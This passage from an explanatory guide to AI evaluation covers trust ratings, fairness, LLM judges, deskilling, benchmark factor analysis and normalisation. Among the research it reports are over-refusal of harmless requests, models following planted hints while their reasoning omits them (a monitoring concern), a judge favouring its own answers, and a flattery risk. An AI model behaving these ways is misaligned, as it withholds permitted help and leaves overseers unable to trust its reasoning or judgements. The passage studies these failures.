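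A confident tone seems to matter less than a persuasive argument. In the third experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, some students got only a flat statement of the "correct" answer, without reasons. This persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation persuaded 42%. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support.

### Should a higher trust rating add points?

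Suppose that greater trust makes people follow advice more often but no better at spotting errors. If they follow a share q of the advice they disagree with, and that advice is right r times and wrong w times, then

net gain in correct decisions = q(r − w)

More trust helps if the system is right in most disagreements, and does harm if it is wrong in most. If following wrong advice does c times as much harm as following correct advice does good, the gain becomes q(r − cw). If the system is right in 60 disagreements and wrong in 20, more trust is harmful once c is above 3, as it easily could be in medicine. A composite that adds points for every rise in trust gives the same bonus whatever r, w and c are.

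A composite that counts higher trust as better can also rank the wrong system first. In Naveed and Fain's results, the version with no special instructions beat the accuracy-first version on both general knowledge and trust. It would therefore win any composite that adds those two scores with positive weights, although it was much more likely to give in to a user who was wrong. Adding a test of accuracy under pressure would help, but the higher trust score would still offset part of the penalty for giving in. Training for higher trust ratings may also make systems more flattering, a risk that Cheng and colleagues raise about training on users' immediate satisfaction.

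A trust rating should not add points to a composite, but it is still worth reporting. People who distrust a good system lose the benefit of its advice, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that this can be as harmful as relying too much on a bad one. Ratings can also help explain behaviour. If C's users often reject correct advice, their rating of 4.4 suggests they need better evidence of its accuracy. If they rated it 6, the cause would more likely be something else, such as an awkward interface. A's rating of 5.6, combined with its 8 incidents per 1,000 tasks, is a warning that users may trust it too much.

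Evaluators should report trust and distrust separately, alongside relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If a composite score needs a component for human use, the net gain in correct decisions is a better choice than trust, because extra trust raises that gain only when people decide better as a result.

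## Which qualities resist being turned into numbers?

The invented table leaves out much that a buyer might care about, such as whether the three systems are fair, whether their explanations are true and what they do to their users' skills. More testing doesn't always help with such qualities. People may disagree about what the quality is, or nobody may be able to observe the right answer. The quality may differ from one user to the next, or its effects may take years to appear. (Rare catastrophes and trust are hard to measure too, but there the evaluator at least has something definite to count or ask.)

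### Fairness and harmlessness

Fairness has more than one definition, and a larger sample can't show which is right. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans for two groups of 100 people each. In the first group 60 people would repay, and in the second 30 would. A system that predicts perfectly approves exactly those 90 people. This is fair if fairness means treating everyone who would repay alike, but not if it means equal approval rates, because the system approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other. To approve 45 people from each group, the bank would have to turn down at least 15 who would repay and lend to at least 15 who would not.

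Harmlessness is contested in the same way. One developer might consider detailed advice on drug doses harmful, while another considers it harmful to refuse that advice to a patient in pain. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre sees the same difficulty with fairness and bias. Its *AI benchmarking* (2025) warns that benchmarks for them may give a "false sense of certainty".

Evaluators can avoid some disputes by naming a score after what they counted. People who define fairness differently can all accept "a 30-point gap in approval rates" as a fact, but they can't all accept "fairness: 70%".

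### Does the stated reasoning reflect the real process?

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Developers hope to catch dangerous intentions by reading these chains, so they need to know how often a chain leaves out something important. But nobody has a readable record of the real process to compare the chains with.

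Researchers therefore plant an influence of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

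When models switch their answers after seeing a hint, the faithfulness rate is the share of those answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In March 2026, Young published rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the newer test, so the higher rates are not good evidence of progress. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

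Later tests show that whether models disclose a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, planted a preference, such as a political leaning, and checked whether 15 open-weight models disclosed that they were tailoring their answers to it. All 15 disclosed this less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for monitoring agents, which get much of their information from tools. In October, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) reported in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that all eleven models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, followed simple hints more often than chance would explain and often did not mention them. When a hint took real computation to follow, most models rarely followed it without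 saying so.

The rate is still only a proxy for faithfulness, partly because it depends on which checker is used. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three automatic checkers on the same 10,276 switched answers and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first with one checker and seventh with another. The checkers disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where two of them gave rates of 97.3% and 53.9%. One accepted almost any mention of the professor, while the other checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

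A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, so those chains had contributed something to the answer. When they sampled 16 chains per question, a small Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once on nearly 90% of questions, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would be enough to produce it, and someone monitoring a model usually reads one chain, not the best of 16.

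Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a model can acknowledge a planted hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metrics for detecting unfaithful reasoning fail when the model's answer is wrong, which is when people most need them.

### Helpful to whom?

Usefulness is hard to score because it depends partly on the reader. A three-line answer about a drug interaction may be ideal for a pharmacist but useless to a patient. Experts in the same field also disagree. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), doctors disagreed on about 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and differences in how the criteria were designed explained little of the disagreement.

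Evaluators usually grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care". A language model, called an LLM judge, then marks the answer on each criterion. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one.

Recent measurements of how well these judges agree with people vary widely. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 medical rubric items. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items. The first judge was not necessarily better. If 95% of answers meet a criterion, a judge that passes everything will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

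κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. The legal judge's kappa was 0.589, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

LLM judges tend to agree less with people on subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same answers. On the quality of the work, the judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with one another, but on two more subjective rubrics, only 58% and 66% as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 healthcare studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though agreement varied widely between tasks.

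Judges can also agree with experts on the winner and little else. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare answers from four AI systems, then gave the same comparisons to three of those systems. The judges generally picked the same best system as the doctors, but their rank correlations with the doctors were only 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Leaving ties aside, Gemini put about 73% of pairs of systems in the doctors' order and GPT-5.5 about 40%, which is worse than a coin toss. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave a correlation of −0.07, so a panel was no remedy. (The winning system was OpenEvidence, whose maker supplied most of the questions and emailed the survey to the doctors. This casts more doubt on its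 victory than on the comparison of judges.)

### Why agreement is not validity

LLM judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) identified the rubric clauses that five judges disagreed on most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

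Experts may disagree for good reasons, so an LLM judge can agree with most of them and still miss a reasonable view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at essays for the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split into several coherent readings, but the 26 LLM judges reproduced only the majority's. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees best with the majority will find it harder to notice a minority reading.

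Experts sometimes disagree, which leaves no single standard to match. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician judged an AI system's responses appropriate in 52% of 50 cases, and another in 70%. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, but whether they were too lenient depends on which clinician was right.

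People and models may also share a bias. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system got better ratings for accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may be more accurate, but a judge that gave higher marks just for length would agree with the doctors more often than its ability to assess accuracy would justify. A judge's overall impression can also affect its marks for several qualities at once, which makes those qualities look more closely related than they are (see "Do different metrics measure different things?").

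### Loss of skill and social harm

To find out whether AI erodes a skill, an evaluator has to test people without the AI and estimate how their skill would have changed if they had never used it:

effect on skill = change in unaided skill with AI use − change in unaided skill without it

Records of AI use show what people produced with help, which can improve while their unaided skill declines. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. A GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they later did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. Another trial discussed in the paper found better unaided scores after AI use, so the effect seems to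 depend on how people use the tool.

Evidence from working doctors is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI. The study had no control group, so a change in patients could explain the fall.

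*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such a system. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could be due to chance. The result does not rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, and this study had no separate control group either.

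Social harm is even harder to quantify. If most people in a country use chatbots, an evaluator studying how chatbots affect public debate has no similar country without them for comparison. Testing single answers won't help much because, as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out, such tests miss patterns like repeated encouragement of dependence.

### Is a crude number better than an impression?

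Some researchers think even a crude number is useful, because other people can check it and improve on it. The Polish and Norwegian figures on loss of skill support this view. They are crude, but they can be compared and their weaknesses show what the next study needs, which makes them much more useful than two doctors' conflicting impressions. Fan argues that current data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, but that researchers could find out by linking people's usage records to their results on later tests without AI.

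Others object that a number draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. *CIRCLE* (2026) argues that evaluators mostly study a model's immediate outputs and see little of its wider effects. In the tutoring trial, a school that tracked only practice scores would have seen a 48% gain and missed the loss of unaided skill. On faithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava similarly worry that developers may train models to mention hints instead of describing their reasoning accurately.

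The objectors also complain of false precision, and the hint test supports them. With 10,276 cases, the standard error of a faithfulness rate is less than half a percentage point, but Young's choice of checker moved the rate by 13 points. An evaluator who published "69.7% ± 0.9" would be reporting the sampling error and omitting the larger error from the choice of checker.

Fan's side has the better case on loss of skill, where the quantity is clear and only the right study is missing, but the objectors are more convincing on fairness and general helpfulness, because a single score hides a choice about whose definition or needs count. Faithfulness falls in between. The test shows that models leave out real influences, since even the most generous checker found no acknowledgement of the hint in 17% of switched answers, but it doesn't support ranking models by honesty.

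### Reporting without a number

Ordered grades are the closest alternative to a numerical score. An evaluator defines "poor", "adequate" and "good" in words, and reviewers choose one. The grades are ordinal, so averaging them would bring back the false precision. If accountants grade System C's explanations "good" and first-time users grade them "poor", the evaluator should report both grades rather than average them to "adequate".

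Structured expert judgement puts the same question to several experts under fixed rules and reports where they differ. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, a model had written answers at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers picked the better of two answers, their pooled choices matched that order with an average rank correlation of 0.91. When they scored each answer with a rubric, the correlation was 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

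Pooling the comparisons was essential, because the lawyers picked the better answer in only 67% of them. The better answers were also usually longer, and by one estimate length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. Comparisons don't show why one answer is better, so a developer who wants to fix faults may still need a rubric.

Documented cases can reveal harms that nobody has thought to count. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff who used AI to plan radiotherapy said they were gradually becoming less sharp at planning by hand. Patients were getting treatment faster, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Such a case can show how a harm develops, but not how common it is.

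The last option is to write "not measured". The checklist by Bean and colleagues asks benchmark authors to acknowledge any aspects they excluded. This matters especially for composites, because leaving a quality out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A report on System C might include these entries beside its scores:

| Quality | Entry for System C (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Completes 74% of tasks in English and 62% in Spanish; no overall fairness score |
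| Stated reasoning | Acknowledges 55% to 70% of planted hints, depending on the checker |
| Helpfulness of explanations | Accountants: good. First-time users: poor |
| Effect on users' skills | Not measured; two users' accounts attached |

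## Do different metrics measure different things?

In the invented table, tasks completed and trust ratings put the three systems in the same order (A, B, C). The two metrics may measure the same thing, but three systems are too few to tell, because two unrelated metrics would rank them identically one time in six. Researchers therefore compare dozens or thousands of AI models on many benchmarks and look at which scores rise and fall together.

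### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959, the American psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two checks on whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test has convergent validity if its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same construct. It has discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different constructs. A reasoning benchmark that ranks models exactly as a spelling test does lacks discriminant validity, even if it agrees closely with other reasoning benchmarks.

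Two tests can also agree because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure every construct by every method and compare the correlations. Suppose an evaluator tests both reasoning and safety, once with multiple-choice questions and once with open questions that an LLM judge marks:

| Pair of tests (invented data) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (judge) | 0.35 |
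| Safety (multiple choice) and safety (judge) | 0.30 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and safety (multiple choice) | 0.65 |
| Reasoning (judge) and safety (judge) | 0.60 |

The test format matters more here than the construct being measured. An evaluator who ran only the two multiple-choice tests might conclude that models that reason well are also safe, even though much of the agreement between the scores comes from skill at multiple choice.

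### How factor analysis works

Fifty benchmarks form 1,225 pairs, too many to read one by one. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved traits, called factors, that could account for all the correlations:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to the same mean and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the loadings, which are numbers for how strongly each factor affects each benchmark, that best reproduce those correlations.
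4. Decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factor of the same rank in random data.
5. Name each factor after the benchmarks that load most heavily on it.

In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains a share of each benchmark's variance equal to its loading squared, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

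Principal component analysis (PCA) is similar to factor analysis, but it finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, whether or not the benchmarks share it. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, preferred factor analysis because it models only the shared variance, so one unusual benchmark can't dominate the result. The percentages of variance explained by the two methods are not directly comparable. When there are several factors, an analyst can "rotate" them, which moves variance between factors without changing how well the whole set fits the data.

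### The curve for a single question

In item response theory, the Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by adding a discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

As before, θ is ability and β is difficulty. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 62% on a question with a = 0.5 and 95% on one with a = 3. The information a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), so for a model near the 50% point, one question with a = 3 gives as much information as 36 questions with a = 0.5.

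In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that discrimination, or how well a question separates models, varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. On three of the eight, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to rank models almost as the full benchmark did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This kind of analysis requires a record of each model's answer to every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these records, partly because factor analysis of individual questions can show whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or reflects formatting and contamination.

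### The case for one general capability

Models that rank high on one capability benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank in another category nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a benchmark in the same category.

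Factor analysis gives similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In tests of human intelligence, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

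Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of a wider set of benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance and gave the benchmarks similar positive weights. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude and the bottom five all came from OpenAI, hence "Claudiness". (The Epoch Capabilities Index, which rests on the first component's dominance, comes up in "How can scores in different units be put on one scale?")

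A dominant component can arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds produce the same correlations. Under Borsboom's definition of validity, a general capability score would be valid only in the deep world, where a single attribute causes the results.

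Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Training experiments are a better test. The temporal reasoning experiments described earlier found little transfer between benchmarks, though only in small models. Unusual tests could help too. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic puzzle test of human intelligence, and the scores correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison included at most ten models.

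### Model generations and missing scores

Most of these samples span several generations of models, which is enough to produce correlations between benchmarks. If release date explains half the variance in each of two benchmarks, their scores will correlate at 0.5 even if nothing else connects them. Krakauer found that date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in five well-known benchmarks, so date alone would produce correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Epoch AI makes the same point about METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

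Researchers can remove the trend associated with release date or model size and see what is left. Krakauer and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both removed the trend for release date. Ryan Kearns removed it for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 19 sets of language and reasoning tasks.

| Study | Measure of generality | Removed | Before | After |
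|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of all variance | Date | 90% | 77% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | First factor's share of shared variance | Date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Mean rank correlation | Size | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general tendency shrinks with each adjustment but remains. The adjustments may remove too much, because if newer and larger models have more general ability, controlling for age and size also removes some of the differences in that ability.

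Missing scores are a separate problem. Only 42% of the cells in Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks had a score. Epoch AI's correlations include pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. For its PCA, Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This method may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

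### How many factors are there?

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, avoided sparse data by using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible factor structures. The one that best balanced fit and prediction had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A single factor left too much unexplained, as did six unrelated factors. But many of the models are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

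When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, they got roughly the same order as the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But of the 40 or so models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one was also in the top 1% by the general factor. A general score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor way to choose among the best.

Other studies find different numbers of factors. Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension and precision, from 60 models and 44 tasks, but they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. The number depends on the tasks and on the rule for keeping factors.

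The size of the largest factor can also depend on the curve assumed to relate ability to scores. Kearns first fitted an ordinary factor model, in which scores rise with ability in a straight line, and found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. His own model uses S-shaped curves and lets an AI system's size influence its capabilities. Its three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. The curves account for nearly all of this change, because a version that kept them but left out size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns, however, presents the change as removing a factor that mostly stood for size. His model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival based on PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant.

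Krakauer argues that the structure is changing. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure comes from four models, which is too few to support a trend. The share stayed above 90% when he added models one at a time in order of release.

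He also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but most of the negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, as did school mathematics with coding.

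The general tendency is well established, then, and the number of additional factors is not. None of these studies says much about safety.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's questions to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on all 56 and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models barely beat the typical one and four on which answer formats distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

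Benchmarks labelled as testing different capabilities often agreed with one another as well as benchmarks with the same label did. To check this on single questions, Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers to held-out questions, first from one ability shared by two benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Reasoning was therefore no easier to distinguish from knowledge than one reasoning benchmark was from another. Only summarisation stood out from the other capabilities.

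Safety benchmarks showed the opposite problem. Two tests of bias, or two of refusal, often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Allowing for separate abilities improved predictions by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on another.

Shared scoring formats explained some of the agreement that did exist. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a construct (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring, sharing a construct no longer predicted similar rankings. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the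 refusal tests that use LLM judges. Benchmark design also mattered for bias, where results for race and gender within one benchmark were more alike than results for gender in two different benchmarks.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they were designed to measure. BBQ, a bias benchmark, contains questions about social situations, such as which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, when the text gives no clue. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model, but it will rise as models get better at reasoning, whether or not they become less biased.

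Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing constructs, so it could be hiding a real difference between reasoning and knowledge. They tested only single-turn tasks, which leaves out agents. Their results held separately for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, since "bias" may cover several distinct things.

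### Refusal against over-refusal

A model can fail on safety by helping with a harmful request or by over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 models on eight benchmarks that cover both failures and truthfulness, then did a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

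Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

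The third factor is less certain. Statistical criteria differed on whether to keep two factors or three, and the factors also match differences in how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a language model as the judge. The two that define the contextual harm factor are the only ones that search answers for set phrases. By Campbell and Fiske's logic, those two may correlate because of their scoring. Shared scoring does not explain the conflict between refusal and over-refusal well, and that conflict would be expected from the content of the tests.

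This clash causes trouble for averages. Suppose the three invented systems take two such tests:

| Invented data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| Average | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Average of the two refusal rates | 32.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |

The first average hides every difference between the systems. If k scores each have a variance of 1 and a mean correlation of r with one another, then

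variance of their average = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, r is −0.18, so the average has a variance of about 0.21. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that it rewards refusal like the other two, raises r to 0.78 and the variance to 0.85. The models' averages are then further apart, so noise in the scores matters less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 chosen questions could reproduce the full ranking of models on this average, and found that the reversal raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with 25 questions picked at random, it rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

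The reversed composite is a better measurement than the original average, but it measures strictness. A system that refused every request would get the highest score, so the composite is unsuitable for picking the safest or most useful system. The original average does reward good behaviour on both tests, but it gives a reckless system and an overcautious one the same score. Reporting the two rates separately avoids both problems.

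### When to report a sub-score

Separate reporting has a drawback, because a score based on a few questions is noisy. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, give two reasons not to report a sub-score: it may be too unreliable to believe, or it may add no information beyond the total score.

The statistician Shelby Haberman combined the two reasons into one test. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, compares how accurately the sub-score and the total each predict the true sub-score, the one a test-taker would get if the test had no random error. As Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states the rule, a sub-score adds value if its reliability is greater than the total's proportional reduction in mean squared error. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences.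 The total's figure can be written as

r² × reliability of the total

where r is the correlation between the true sub-score and the true total.

Suppose a long reasoning test has a reliability of 0.95 and includes 30 questions about time, whose sub-score has a reliability of 0.70. If the correlation r between models' true total scores and their true skill with time is 0.9, the total explains 0.81 × 0.95, or 77%, of the variance in that skill. The sub-score explains only 70%, so the total is the better predictor. If r is 0.7, the total explains only 47%, and the sub-score is well worth reporting. With 90 questions about time, the sub-score's reliability would rise to about 0.88, making it the better predictor even when r is 0.9.

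A dominant general factor makes r high, so many capability sub-scores based on a few dozen questions would probably fail this test. The sample also matters because including very old models raises the correlation between the sub-score and the total. But the test evaluates predictions across all models together, so it can miss an exception such as GPT-5 (high), which scored zero on Gaia2's Time tasks despite its high average.

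### Capability and safety as composites

An average of capability benchmarks behaves like a reflective composite because its components correlate strongly, although nobody has shown that a single ability causes the results. Safety is closer to a formative composite. Most people want a safe and useful system to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, whether or not the same models do well on all three. As Desai and colleagues also point out, weak or negative correlations are no more of an objection to such a composite than to an Apgar score.

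Adding a near-duplicate metric does little harm to a reflective composite, but it changes what a formative composite means. Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, five test whether models refuse harmful requests and one tests over-refusal. In a plain average of the eight, refusing harmful requests would count five times as much as answering harmless ones, even if nobody intended that weighting.

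## How can scores in different units be put on one scale?

The four columns of the invented table can't be meaningfully averaged as they stand, because completion is a percentage, incidents are a rate and trust is a rating from 1 to 7. A high number is also good in three of the columns but bad in the other. Evaluators therefore normalise the scores, which means converting them to a common scale before combining them. The European Commission's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), a set of training slides on composite indicators, also notes that without normalisation a metric with a larger spread can have too much influence on the total. The slides warn that different normalisation methods may lead to different rankings, as happens with the invented systems.

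### Six methods and their assumptions

| Method | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | (x − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) | The whole range of possible scores is relevant |
| Min-max | (x − lowest observed) / (highest observed − lowest observed) | The gap between the best and worst system tested matters equally on every metric |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | One standard deviation among the systems tested matters equally on every metric |
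| Distance from references | (x − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference) | The gap between the references matters equally on every metric |
| Elo rating | P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400)) | One strength per system, R, explains all its wins and losses |
| Latent trait | Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) | One ability, C, explains all the scores, and the curve has the right shape |

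If lower is better, as with incidents, the evaluator first reverses the direction. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, negates such scores and then applies min-max, so the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however close they are. Two systems with accuracies of 81% and 80% would also get 1 and 0. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that min-max may exaggerate small differences.

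Elo ratings come from chess. A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The ratings use only who won, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. They also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each metric counted as one game between two systems, the ratings would amount to a vote among the metrics (see "Can ranking by votes avoid choosing weights?").

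### Equal weights, different winners

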